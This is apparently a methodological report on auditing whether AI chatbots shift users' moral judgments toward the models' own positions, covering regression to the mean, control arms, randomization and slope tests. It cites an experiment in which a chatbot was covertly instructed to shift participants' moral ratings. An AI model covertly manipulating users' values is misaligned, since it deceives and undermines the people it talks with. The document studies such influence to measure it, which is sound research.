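On a scale from 1 to 9 with a mean of 5 and the dilemma retest's correlation of .66, a user who first answers 8 has an expected second answer of 5 + 0.66 × 3, or 6.98. This drop of about one point is expected even if nobody influences the user, but it looks like a pull toward any default position below 8. By the same formula, a user who starts at 2 is expected to rise to 3.02. If the model's default is 4, both users appear to have moved toward it.

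The formula assumes that answers are equally spread out on both occasions. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* (Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello, 2026) gives the general version, which multiplies r by the second standard deviation and divides it by the first. In its example, parents' and children's heights have a correlation of 0.5, with standard deviations of 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children. The multiplier is 0.5 × 2.8 / 2, or 0.7, so the children of parents 2 inches above average are expected to be 1.4 inches above average. An auditor should estimate the multiplier from the control arm, because one estimated from answers to trolley problems may not apply to questions about promises.

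Medical researchers are familiar with the mistake of treating regression toward the mean as real change. *Regression toward the mean* gives the example of rehabilitation programs, where evaluators who forget about this effect credit the program with a patient's whole recovery. It warns that people are likely to interpret such changes "as a real drift".

Two methods guard well against regression to the mean. One compares users with members of the control arm who started from the same rating, since regression affects both equally. The other measures users twice before the conversation, sorts them into high and low by the first measurement, and counts revisions from the second. A user who scored 8 on the first measurement has an expected score of 6.98 on the second. If nothing influences the user, the expected score after the conversation is also 6.98, so regression no longer produces an apparent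 shift.

### A test case from Hong Kong

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* shows how hard it can be to rule out regression afterwards. In this experiment, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated eight mild wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they had a five-minute conversation and then rated the same wrong again. Four of the conversations were about the wrong itself, with a chatbot covertly instructed to shift the rating. The other four, the control condition, were about neutral topics such as whether cats are better than dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight wrongs again.

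The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, with the direction chosen at random if it was exactly 5. Regression to the mean would also move the ratings in these directions. The averages below come from the 26 participants with ratings in every row.

| | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
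| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The raw ratings are the safest guide to this study because the standardized effect sizes in its abstract and main text do not match. The largest is 2.07 in one and 2.27 in the other.

Regression to the mean could explain much of this. If ratings regress toward the control average of 5.40, a test-retest correlation of .81 would produce the whole immediate fall from 7.49 to 7.10, so the shift toward leniency is open to doubt. The same correlation would produce only a third of the rise from 3.19 to 4.44. Explaining the whole rise would take a correlation of .43, which is implausibly low for two answers given a few minutes apart, so the immediate shift toward strictness looks real.

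The two-week results are less certain. If we assume the dilemma retest's correlation of .66, regression to the mean alone would lower the high ratings to 6.78, which is further than they fell, and would explain about half of the rise in the low ratings. This is only a rough check, because the correlation comes from different people and scenarios, and a shorter gap between ratings. But it shows that the lasting effect needs a better comparison than the last row of the table.

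The steady control average does not rule out regression to the mean, because it would stay steady even if regression were strong. For example, two control items with first ratings of 8.0 and 2.8 average 5.40. At a correlation of .66, their expected second ratings are 7.12 and 3.68, which still average 5.40 even though each item has moved by almost a point. The study reports the high and low discussed items separately, so their movements cannot cancel out in this way.

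The study's overall persuasion index has the same flaw. For discussed items, it counts any movement in the chatbot's intended direction as positive, so regression to the mean raises it. For control items, it counts upward movement as positive regardless of the initial rating, so regression largely cancels out. Right after the conversations, the index was 0.087 for discussed items and −0.020 for control items. Two weeks later, it was 0.158 and 0.030. Some of the gap at each point may come from this difference in scoring.

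To check for regression to the mean, the researchers split the control items in the supplement into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. From the first rating to the second, the discussed items changed significantly more than the matching controls in both directions (p = .045 for leniency and .008 for strictness), and neither set of controls changed significantly on its own. These results support an immediate effect, but the supplement gives no averages for the split controls, so readers cannot judge how much regression occurred.

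For the follow-up, the researchers compared the second rating with the third. Ratings of the high control items fell significantly over those two weeks, which the researchers attribute to regression, while ratings of the items on which the chatbot had argued for leniency held steady. They conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the same pattern could occur if it had not. For example, if the high controls went from 7.5 to 7.5 to 7.0 and the discussed items from 7.5 to 7.1 to 7.0, both would end at the same rating, with no remaining effect from the chatbot.

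The researchers could settle this with data they already have. They could sort the control items by the chatbot's rule, then compare the change from the first rating to the third in those items with the change in discussed items that started at the same rating.

The same participants also went through both conditions, so the first could affect their answers in the second. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies the simplest design of this kind, in which everyone gets two treatments in random order. In one survey experiment that the paper reanalyzes, using both rounds roughly halved the standard error. But the estimate is correct only if the two treatments carry over equally to the next answer. If they don't, the estimate is off by half the difference. The standard test for carryover offers little protection. When Liu and Zhang altered real data to create a carryover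 effect of 0.20 scale points, the test did not detect it.

In moral reflection, some conversations are likely to affect later answers more than others. Someone who meets a consideration in a conversation about nepotism can still draw on it when the next scenario is about a judge and a friend, whereas a chat about cats gives them little to draw on. If leniency spread to the control items in the Hong Kong study, the chatbot's effect would look smaller than it was. An audit can avoid this problem by giving each user only one facilitator.

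Even if every effect in the study is real, the study shows homogenisation, not directional drift, because the chatbot pushed people toward the middle from both sides. This matters for an audit because noise and influence both shifted positions toward the middle, and comparison with a control group whose average never moved could not separate the two.

### The same dispute in psychotherapy

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before chatbots. In 1955 Rosenthal reported that clients whose therapy had gone well held values more like their therapist's than less successful clients did. In 1967 Welkowitz, Cohen and Ortmeyer reported that therapists' values were closer to those of their own patients than to those of patients paired with them at random, and closest to those of the patients rated most improved. Bondy reviews both results in *Completed Psychotherapies* (1969). The natural reading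 is that patients' values move toward their therapists' during successful treatment.

Other explanations fit the same data. Clients may stay with a therapist who already shares their outlook. Bondy had earlier found that, among students at a university counseling center who came for at least three hours, values correlated with the counselors' values. Among students who left sooner, one set of values did not. A study that measured only the clients who stayed would have found agreement even if nobody had changed. Raters may also see more improvement in patients who have come to sound sensible by the raters' own standards.

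Regression to the mean and ordinary recovery could also explain why clients' values move closer to their therapists'. People tend to enter therapy when they are doing badly. If their answers then return toward their usual level, they become more like most people's answers, and therapists' values may be close to those of most people too. Uncontrolled comparisons are known to overstate the effects of treatment. Across 45 meta-analyses, studies that compared a single group before and after treatment found an average effect of 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 for studies with a comparison group.

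Later work did not resolve the question. Kessel and McBrearty concluded in a 1967 review that therapists communicate their values to patients, but conceded that the studies were hard to compare. Bondy then looked for the mechanism by scoring how often therapists conveyed two values, responsibility and trust, in recordings of 35 completed therapies, and found no relation to how well the therapy had gone. *Values in Psychotherapy*, a 1996 review, associates good outcomes with therapist and client values that are similar but not identical. More recently, *Psychotherapy as an Exercise in Value Conversion* used films of three famous therapists with the same client to argue that attempts to convert a client's values are integral to therapy, but found less evidence that they succeed.

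A patient's answers can move closer to the therapist's because the patient adopts the therapist's values, because of selection, or because of regression to the mean, so more before-and-after measurements of the same kind would not have settled the argument. To separate these explanations, researchers would have had to randomly assign patients to therapists whose values were known and different.

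## Assigning users at random to different facilitators

An auditor of language models can use software to assign each new user at random to model A, model B or a control arm, whereas psychotherapy researchers could rarely decide which therapist a patient saw. The auditor has also already established the models' default positions, and so knows how the facilitators differ before the first conversation.

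### What random assignment removes

When users choose their own facilitator, their views can appear to drift toward its position even if it has no influence on them. Suppose model A's answers present promises as less binding than model B's do. People who are already coming to see promises as less binding may prefer model A, and their answers would keep shifting in that direction whichever model they talked to. An auditor comparing the two groups would see model A's users moving toward model A's position.

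When chance decides, people who are already changing their minds end up in every arm in about equal numbers. So do people whose first answer was unusually high or low, people who answer carelessly, and people who have just read a news story about care homes. Regression to the mean, noise and outside events still move the answers, but they move each arm's average by about the same amount. Subtracting one arm's change from another's removes them:

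effect of A relative to B = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

This difference is the quantity the study is designed to estimate (its estimand). The averages below are invented and show agreement with the promise item from the item bank, on which model A's default position is 2.4 and model B's is 4.9.

| Arm | Before | After | Change | Change minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.8 | 4.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
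| Model B | 4.8 | 4.7 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Control | 4.8 | 4.6 | −0.2 | |

Agreement fell by 0.5 points among model A's users, by 0.1 among model B's, and by 0.2 in the control arm. Compared with the control arm, model A lowered agreement by 0.3 points and model B raised it by 0.1. The models therefore moved their users 0.4 points apart, each toward its own default position. With only a before-and-after comparison, the whole fall in each group would look like the model's effect.

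Random assignment never balances the arms perfectly, but the imbalances tend to shrink as the number of users grows. In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the groups that later used chatbots with opposed principles started 0.02 standard deviations apart on one moral score and 0.09 apart on the other. An auditor can correct for such gaps by comparing the final answers of users who gave the same first answer. This estimates the same quantity as subtracting one arm's average change from the other's, usually with less noise.

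Random assignment does not prevent bias from what users do afterwards. Some may leave because the model irritates them, and others may consult a different chatbot at home. The safest approach is an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every user in the arm they were assigned to, whatever they went on to do. This tends to understate a model's influence, because some users assigned to it relied on something else, but it keeps the groups comparable.

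### One model with two sets of values

The cleanest way to get facilitators with different values is to give one model two sets of instructions. Lyu and colleagues used GPT-4o for both their rule-based and utilitarian chatbots. The interface, settings and underlying model were the same, so a difference between the arms most likely comes from the principles.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of the chatbots and averaged about 49 exchanges with it over the 20 dilemmas, or two to three per dilemma. The table shows how much their process dissociation scores had changed, in standardized units, since the first measurement a week before the conversations.

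| | Rule-based chatbot | Utilitarian chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological score, right after | +0.83 | −0.05 | +0.88 |
| Deontological score, two weeks later | +0.60 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| Utilitarian score, right after | −0.16 | +0.84 | −1.00 |
| Utilitarian score, two weeks later | −0.15 | +0.68 | −0.83 |

Because the groups started with similar scores, the differences in the last column are close to the gaps in final scores that the researchers report. They are also the only figures in the table that rest on random assignment. The study had no untreated arm, so nobody knows how the scores would have changed without a chatbot. If judging the same 20 dilemmas a second time raised the deontological score by 0.4 on its own, the rule-based chatbot would have added 0.43 and the utilitarian chatbot would have subtracted 0.45, but the difference would still be 0.88. The experiment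 therefore shows that the chatbots made the groups' scores diverge, but not how much each chatbot contributed. Memory of the 20 dilemmas may also account for part of the gap.

The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group whose members judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Users of the rule-based chatbot scored 0.63 higher than the control group on deontological inclination and 0.60 lower on utilitarian inclination. Users of the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.61 higher than the control group on utilitarian inclination and about the same on deontological inclination.

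The 0.60 is surprising, because utilitarian scores fell by only 0.16 among users of the rule-based chatbot in the first experiment, and that change was not statistically significant. Perhaps repeating the dilemmas raised utilitarian scores in that experiment and offset most of the fall. But this is a guess, since the two experiments also used different participants. The second experiment can't test it, because it didn't measure participants beforehand. It also had no follow-up. An audit needs both the first experiment's before-and-after measurements and the second's control arm in the same study.

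Both experiments lost people after recruitment. In the first experiment, 34 of 160 recruits did not finish all three waves. Those who left before the second wave had no chatbot yet, so losing them can't bias the comparison, but losing those who left later could. In the second experiment, the published test statistics imply final groups of 92 for the rule-based chatbot, 85 for the utilitarian chatbot and 97 for the control arm. If each arm began with the 100 people the researchers planned, the utilitarian arm lost 15 people and the control arm lost 3.

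The scoring method caused some of the exclusions. Process dissociation divides by one minus the utilitarian score, so it cannot produce a deontological score for someone who gives the utilitarian answer every time. The researchers dropped one such person from the first experiment and four from the second. These may be the people whom a utilitarian chatbot influenced most, so dropping them may make its effect look smaller. Ratings from an item bank don't require these exclusions.

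The second experiment also asked for opinions on 11 proposed policies. According to the researchers' analysis, the rule-based chatbot raised deontological inclination, which lowered support for ten of the policies. Support fell most for abortion rights, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. The chatbot lowered support both for restricting firearms and for using torture to interrogate terrorists, so opinions did not simply move to the political left or right.

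The study randomized which chatbot people used, not whether they became more deontological, so those who did may have differed in other ways that also affect their views on policy. The claim that the chatbot changed policy views by changing people's moral inclinations therefore rests on stronger assumptions than the claim that it changed those inclinations.

Steering may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. A chatbot with strict utilitarian instructions applies the same principle to all 20 dilemmas, whereas an unsteered model may be strict about promises and relaxed about white lies. An auditor can check for exaggeration by giving the steered versions the item bank. If they answer the promise item with 1.5 and 6.5, they are 5 points apart, twice the 2.5-point gap between models A and B. If influence grows in proportion to the gap, the auditor can halve the influence found with the steered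 pair to get a rough figure for the public models. Milder instructions would make this assumption unnecessary.

The steering should also leave the facilitator's role unchanged. If the instructions turn a model that asks questions into one that argues, the study measures persuasion. The auditor can use the same facilitation instructions in both arms and vary only a short passage about values.

### Models in public use

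The alternative is to compare models that people already use. Rahman and colleagues randomly assigned 50 people each to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a fixed text. Everyone advised three strangers in turn on dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to others. AI was involved only in advising the second stranger. In one dilemma, a 23-year-old who looks after a sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease two hours away.

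To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave all three models the same instructions. The interface called each of them an "AI assistant" so that brand reputations could not affect the result. Every conversation began with the same message, which asked what was worth considering, so that no model could pick up a participant's leaning from the first turn.

The parallel forms come from an existing value questionnaire, which has 57 short descriptions of people, three for each of 19 values. Each form has one description per value, and participants rate how similar each person described is to them. In a trial with 100 people, scores on each form correlated between .88 and .97 with scores on the whole questionnaire.

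The forms were not perfectly interchangeable. Average scores on some groups of values differed by as much as 0.37 points between forms, about the size of the effects the researchers later found. They therefore varied the order of the forms within each arm and adjusted for the form in their analysis.

The main outcome was personal focus, the weight participants gave to achievement, power and independence relative to security, tradition and concern for others. The researchers calculated each model's effect as the change among its users since the first dilemma minus the change among readers of the fixed text. Right after the conversations, the effect was 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) for ChatGPT, 0.38 points (0.46) for Claude and 0.31 points (0.37) for Gemini. By the next dilemma, the effects were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

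The largest gap between models right after the conversations was about 0.12 points. This is weak evidence that the models have equal effects, because the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was at least about 0.37 points. One model could have had twice the influence of another without the experiment detecting it.

The comparison with readers also has a problem, which the researchers acknowledge. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time and reflection. The chat arms spent between 12.4 and 13.7 minutes on the second dilemma, while the readers spent 9.1. Chat participants also had to put their thoughts into words before writing their advice.

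Rahman and colleagues think the most likely reason all three models moved people the same way is that the models started with a shared leaning. Earlier audits found that commercial models tend to reflect the priorities of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, which put more weight on autonomy and achievement. Companies also develop their models in overlapping linguistic and cultural environments and use similar methods to train them to follow human preferences.

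This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers didn't measure how much weight the models gave to personal interests in these conversations, and the models shared their instructions and opening message as well as any leaning. Discussing a problem with an attentive assistant might make people think more about achievement, whatever the assistant's values. Steering one of the models toward social obligations would help decide between these explanations. If its users also moved toward personal focus, the models' values would be an unlikely cause.

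When public models differ in their effects, their values may have little to do with the difference. The median first reply was 191 words from Claude, 151 from ChatGPT and 87 from Gemini, and models also differ in warmth, vocabulary and how many questions they ask. In this experiment, the number of words participants received did not predict how far their priorities moved, but a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

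The auditor should look for two models whose default positions differ in one direction on some items and in the opposite direction on others, because this makes it easier to separate the effects of values from those of style. Suppose that model A is more relaxed than model B about promises but stricter about eating meat. If a friendlier tone makes model A's users more lenient, their ratings should fall on both items relative to those of model B's users. If values are responsible, their ratings should fall on promises and rise on meat.

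### Facilitators who lean the same way

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues found no clear difference between its three chat arms. The shift they shared was visible only by comparison with a fourth arm, whose participants did not talk with a model. An auditor who compared only the chat arms might have concluded that none of the models influenced anyone. An experiment with six models also found no overall difference between them, which leaves open whether all six moved people the same way.

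Political scientists have faced this problem with human facilitators. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe on how to use oil revenue. Each of the 148 discussion groups had a randomly assigned leader. On many questions, the leader's identity accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions.

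Leaders would account for some of the variation even if they had no influence. To see why, imagine that every leader runs just one group. Knowing the leader would then be the same as knowing the group, so leaders would "account for" 100% of the variation. When leaders run several groups each, the share to expect by chance is:

(leaders − 1) / (groups − 1)

One of the researchers' analyses has one observation per leader and between 30 and 40 observations in total, which puts the number of leaders in that range. With 148 groups, the share of variance that leaders would be expected to explain by chance is 29/147, or 20%, if there were 30 leaders, and 39/147, or 27%, if there were 40. The observed share of one third exceeds both. Subtracting the chance share and dividing by one minus the chance share corrects for this and leaves between 9 and 17%.

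The influence itself is well supported. After allowing for differences between locations, the researchers could still rule out chance at the 95% level on seven of twelve questions, and at the 90% level on nine. If there were no influence, they would expect about one question at most to pass at each level.

A simple model in the paper shows that a small share of variation can also reflect considerable power. In the model, a group decides between two options, and a leader who dislikes its choice can overturn it with probability β. If groups and leaders each favor either option half the time, leaders' preferences account for a share β² of the variation in outcomes. A corrected share of 9 to 17% then means that leaders can overturn an unwelcome decision about 30 to 40% of the time. The exact relationship changes in other versions of the model, but β is never smaller than the share.

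It is less clear that the leaders changed anyone's mind. They both guided the discussions and reported the groups' conclusions, so some may have slanted their reports toward their own views. Participants may also have kept quiet in front of a leader who disagreed with them. In participants' private answers, average opinion shifted significantly only on the preferred tax rate, which fell from 16% to 11%. On the other questions, different leaders may have pulled people in different directions, leaving the average about the same. An audit should therefore rely on users' private answers and never on a facilitator's summary of their conclusions.

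Humphreys and colleagues state that they could not measure the total effect of leadership with their design, because every group had a leader. They compare this to studying electoral systems. If countries with different systems have different outcomes, the systems matter, even though no country holds elections without one. If the outcomes are the same, the systems might still matter, because they could all have the same effect. To rule this out, researchers would need a benchmark with no system. Similarly, a difference in outcomes between users of two language models is evidence that at least one model influences its users, but finding no difference is not evidence that neither does.

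A later experiment in Tanzania did include people who had no facilitator. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) reports a poll of 2,001 adults about the country's new gas reserves. The researchers invited 401 of them, chosen at random, to watch a half-hour video and then attend a two-day event with experts and small-group discussions. Others only watched the video, and the rest did neither. The organizers split the 370 people who attended into 25 groups of about 15, assigned each group a facilitator at random, and reshuffled the groups halfway through.

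The organizers designed the event to keep facilitators from steering it. Facilitators encouraged people to speak but kept their opinions to themselves, and no group had to vote or reach a consensus. Participants gave their final answers individually by telephone weeks later.

Participants hardly moved toward their facilitators' views. If one facilitator's initial view was a point higher than another's, participants' final answers were 0.023 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.07. Even the top of this range would be a weak influence. If models A and B had an effect that large, the 2.5-point gap between their default positions on promises would move their users less than 0.2 points apart.

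The contrast with São Tomé suggests that a facilitator's influence depends on the format. In Tanzania, facilitators stayed passive, groups did not need to agree, and nobody depended on the facilitator to record their views. The designs also differ in what they could detect. Each Tanzanian facilitator led only one session per topic, so the researchers could not separate a facilitator's general effect from other features of the group, such as an unusually forceful member. The only facilitator effect they could test for was whether participants moved toward views the facilitator had reported beforehand. They also checked whether final answers differed between groups for any reason, and found no significant differences.

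Yet the event as a whole changed opinions. Compared with people who received no treatment, those invited to it (including the 31 who stayed at home) became less supportive of paying gas revenue directly to households, by 0.29 standard deviations, and more supportive of exporting the gas, by 0.27. The video alone changed neither opinion. Something at the event moved participants in one direction, whichever facilitator they had.

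Sandefur and colleagues attribute the shift to deliberation itself. The experts' answers or the other participants' arguments could have caused it. A conviction that nearly all the facilitators shared could also have caused it, although their passive role makes this less likely. Comparing facilitators cannot rule this out, because a shared view does not vary from group to group. For the same reason, showing that two language models have the same effect on users does not show that the effect is harmless.

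### Choosing the arms

An audit therefore needs at least one control arm, and its result will depend on what people in that arm do. The table lists four possibilities.

| Activity in the control arm | What the comparison removes | What it leaves mixed with the model's lean |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the questions only | Noise, regression to the mean, outside events | Effects of thinking about the question and of using a chatbot |
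| Talking with the model about another topic | The above, plus the time spent and the experience of using a chatbot | Effects of thinking about the question |
| Reflecting alone, aloud or in writing | Noise, regression, outside events, and effects of thinking about the question | Effects of being in a conversation |
| Reading a fixed text on the question | Noise, regression, outside events, and exposure to the considerations in the text | Effects of a live exchange and of any extra time it takes |

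Reflecting alone is usually the best comparison for measuring drift. People who think about a promise may change their minds without any help, and an auditor should not count that change as the model's influence. People reflecting alone should have as much time as the conversations take, which would have avoided the problem in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. A model might still shift people's views further than solitary thought does because it offers them better arguments, so a difference between the two groups does not by itself prove bias.

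A fixed text is riskier if a model wrote it. Rahman and colleagues built theirs from the output of the same three models that participants talked with, although they limited it to facts and considerations already in the dilemma. If the text still had the models' shared leaning, the readers would have moved in the same direction as everyone else, and subtracting the readers' change would have hidden part of the effect. An auditor who wants a reading arm should have people write the text and give each side the same number of words.

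People in different arms may also talk to each other. In Tanzania, the researchers followed untreated people who lived in the same villages or city blocks as those who received the treatment, and found no sign that opinions had spread. An audit inside a single school or company could assign each class or team to a single facilitator, or keep some teams out of the study for comparison.

An audit with enough users could have five arms: models A and B as the public uses them, a strict and a relaxed version of model A, and people who reflect alone. The public models show whether drift occurs in practice, and the strict and relaxed versions help explain it. More arms require more users, so a smaller audit should keep the two public models and the solo arm.

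Suppose users of models A and B both become more relaxed about promises than people who reflect alone, and by the same amount. If the strict version of model A makes its users stricter, the models' values can move people, and a leaning that A and B share is a likely cause of the common shift. If users of the strict version become just as relaxed as the other chatbot users, the cause is more likely something about discussing a promise with a chatbot. For instance, describing the mother's situation to the chatbot may make the harm to her more vivid. The auditor would then have found a real effect of AI-assisted reflection, but not directional drift.

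## Testing whether revisions move toward a model's defaults

After the second round of answers, the auditor has each user's change on each item and each model's default position on the same scale. The simplest test uses only the direction of each change. The later tests use more of the data and rule out more alternative explanations.

### Counting directions

In the earlier example of 1,000 users with one commitment each, 140 revised it, 85 toward the model's default position and 55 away from it. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, the auditor would expect 70 in each direction, with a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.5 × 0.5), or √35. The count is 15 above that expectation, so:

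z = 15 / √35 = 2.54

An imbalance at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 1.1% of the time (p ≈ .011).

This calculation treats the revisions as independent, which is wrong if users revise several commitments each. A man who becomes more relaxed about a promise to his mother may also become more relaxed about lying to spare her feelings. Such clustering inflates the variance of the count by a factor called the design effect. If every reviser contributes two revisions and the two correlate at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + (2 − 1) × 0.5, or 1.5. This lowers z to 2.54 / √1.5, or 2.07, and raises p to about .038.

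A more serious problem is the assumption that, without a lean, revisions would split evenly between moving toward the default and moving away from it. Suppose that the model's default is 1.5 on a seven-point scale and most users start at 6 or 7. Someone at 7 can only move down, so most revisions would move toward the default even if they were only noise. The bias is reversed on items where users start exactly at the default, because they can only move away from it. The auditor should therefore set the expected share by measuring how often people in the control arm move toward the default.

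Estimating that share from a control arm makes the test less precise. If the control arm also has 140 revisions and 70 of them go in the default's direction, comparing the two arms gives a z of only 1.80 (p ≈ .07), because both shares contain sampling error. If 77 of the control arm's revisions go in that direction, z drops to 0.97 and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Comparing shares also leaves out everyone who kept their commitment. Random assignment makes whole arms comparable, but the people who revise in one arm may differ from those who revise in the other. The auditor can avoid this by scoring every user +1 for a revision toward the default, −1 for one away from it and 0 for no revision, then comparing the arms' averages.

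This score has its own weakness, because it can indicate a lean when a facilitator increases the number of revisions without favoring either side. Suppose 64 of 1,000 control users revise and, because of the scale's shape, 40 move toward the default and 24 away. The average score across all 1,000 users is +0.016. A facilitator that doubled the number of revisions without changing the split would score +0.032.

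An auditor can report both measures and choose items on which users start on both sides of the default. Repeating the analysis without users who start at the ends of the scale also helps. Frantzi and colleagues did this in their experiment on feminism, and also fitted an ordered beta regression, which models answers at the ends of a scale separately from those in between. Their results changed little, so answers at the ends of the scale probably do not explain why the chatbot without a stance moved opinion toward "not far enough".

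### The alignment slope

Comparing two facilitator models removes most of these difficulties. For each item, the auditor subtracts one model's default position from the other's to get the default gap, then subtracts the average changes among their users in the same order to get the change gap. If the models move users toward their own positions, items with larger default gaps should have larger change gaps in the same direction. The invented figures below are for two models, C and D, whose defaults differ more sharply than those of models A and B.

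| Item | Default gap (C − D) | Change gap (C − D) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | +2 | +0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.12 | 0.24 |
| 5 | −4 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The alignment slope is the slope of a regression of the change gaps on the default gaps. Because the default gaps average zero here, it is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squared default gaps:

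slope = 2.14 / 40 = 0.0535

The two groups of users therefore moved apart by about 5% of the gap between their models' defaults. When the defaults are 4 points apart, the slope predicts that the groups will move about 0.21 points apart. The Tanzanian estimate for human facilitators, 0.023, measures a similar quantity, and its confidence interval extends past 0.0535.

To check whether this could be a coincidence, the auditor can shuffle the change gaps among the items and recalculate the slope each time. Five items have 120 possible orders. The observed order gives the steepest possible slope because the change gaps rise in step with the default gaps, and only the exact reverse gives an equally steep slope in the other direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/120, or about .017, the lowest that five such items can produce. Four items would have only 24 possible orders, so the p-value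 could be no lower than 2/24, or about .083, however many users took part.

The shuffle assumes that, without drift, any change gap could have belonged to any item. This assumption is doubtful if some items are much noisier than others, or if three of the five are effectively the same question about family duty. The auditor should merge near-duplicates before counting the items.

#### What cancels and what remains

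Anything that affects both groups equally on an item, including the limits of the scale, cancels out of that item's change gap, as in any comparison between randomly assigned arms. A difference in style between the arms shifts the change gaps but not the slope, if its effect is the same on every item. Suppose that model C's friendlier tone raises agreement by 0.1 points on every item. The change gaps become 0.35, 0.15, 0.12, −0.02 and −0.10, but the slope is still 0.0535, and the regression's intercept rises by 0.1.

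Bias from dropout does not cancel, and neither does a style difference that varies with the default gap. If model C writes longer and more vivid replies only on the items where its default differs most from model D's, the slope will include the effect of vividness. Stronger arguments can also produce a positive slope if each model gives better arguments on the items where its position is better supported.

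The slope also cannot reveal a leaning that the models share. Rahman and colleagues plotted each group's average change as a direction on a circle of values, where neighboring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. The directions for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini users lay within 10.4 degrees of one another. The readers' average change was about a third as large and in a different direction. Any two of the three models would therefore have provided almost no difference in direction from which to calculate a slope.

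Errors in measuring the default positions usually bias the estimated slope toward zero. If 10% of the variation in the measured default gaps were noise, a true slope of 0.0535 would be estimated as about 0.048.

#### A published comparison across items

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used a closely related method in *DeliberationBench*. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, three quarters of them about an assigned policy topic and the rest about travel. For each of 65 proposals, they compared the average change in opinion with the change among earlier participants in a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens studies balanced materials, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups.

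Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the policy conversations. The association was significant both for questions on American politics (p = .02) and for questions on chatbots (p = .01). Among people who had talked about travel, it was not significant for either set (p = .46 and .26). But the travel group was only a third as large and its averages were noisier, so this contrast is weaker evidence than it seems that the policy conversations were responsible. A direct test would compare the associations in the two groups.

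The study did not test for directional drift because it used the poll results as its reference, not the models' own positions. An audit could use the same design with the models' default positions as the reference.

### Predictable changes of mind

A positive slope is evidence that facilitators moved their users apart, but this may be because users learned from them. Another test applies to credences (degrees of belief expressed as probabilities) and compares users with a rational reviser.

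Suppose a woman is 60% confident that a promise to a parent is binding even if keeping it would harm the parent. She expects a conversation to leave her either 40% or 80% confident. If the two outcomes are equally likely, her expected future confidence is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 80, or 60%, which matches her present confidence. If she thought she was three times as likely to end at 40% as at 80%, her expected confidence would be 50%, and she should have lowered her present confidence to 50% before the conversation.

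Economists call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains why beliefs should behave this way with a question: if you expect to change your mind, why haven't you done so already? *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) cites versions of this rule from philosophy and statistics going back to the 1970s. It argues that if just thinking about the data you might see gives you a reason to adjust your probabilities, those probabilities must have been faulty or incomplete.

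Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the rule into statistical tests. Nothing a person knew beforehand should predict which way their belief changes. So if a researcher multiplies each change by a quantity the person already knew, called an instrument, the products should average zero.

Their main test uses an instrument based on how far the first credence is from 50%. It detects people who keep drifting back toward uncertainty, but not directional drift. They point out that a group in which everyone moved from 50% to 75% would pass, although the movement is entirely predictable. In a footnote, they suggest a better instrument for an audit, the distance between the first credence and a known point that might attract beliefs. The model's own credence could serve as that point.

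This distance includes the noise in the user's first answer, which brings regression to the mean back in. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out the resulting bias. When a researcher regresses a rational reviser's changes on noisy measurements of the earlier belief, the expected slope is:

−(noise variance) / (variance of true beliefs + noise variance)

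This bias equals the test-retest correlation minus 1. With the dilemma retest's correlation of .66, people nobody had influenced would have a slope of −0.34 instead of 0, as if they were overreacting. Akke and colleagues confirmed the bias on a simulated agent that updated perfectly. Its slope was −0.035 before correction and 0.002 after. The correction uses the measurement before last, whose noise is unrelated to the noise in the change. This is another reason to measure users twice before the conversation.

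Which model a user had is a better variable for this test than the distance between the user's first answer and the model's position. Users are assigned to models at random, so the assignment, unlike the distance, is unrelated to the noise in their first answers. Suppose that users of two models start with the same average credence, and afterwards one group's average is 6 percentage points below the other's. An auditor who knows which model a user had can then predict something about the user's revision, and that needs an explanation.

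#### What a violation would mean

Individual users can be rational and still drift toward a model's positions, because a user who has no idea which way the model leans cannot foresee the effect. But a rational user still has expectations about how a chatbot selects the considerations it raises. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* explains that if those expectations are correct, a source can control how widely beliefs spread out by choosing what evidence to reveal, but the average of those beliefs must still equal the starting belief. If users' changes of mind go toward a model's positions across many items, they may not be allowing enough for how the model chooses what to raise.

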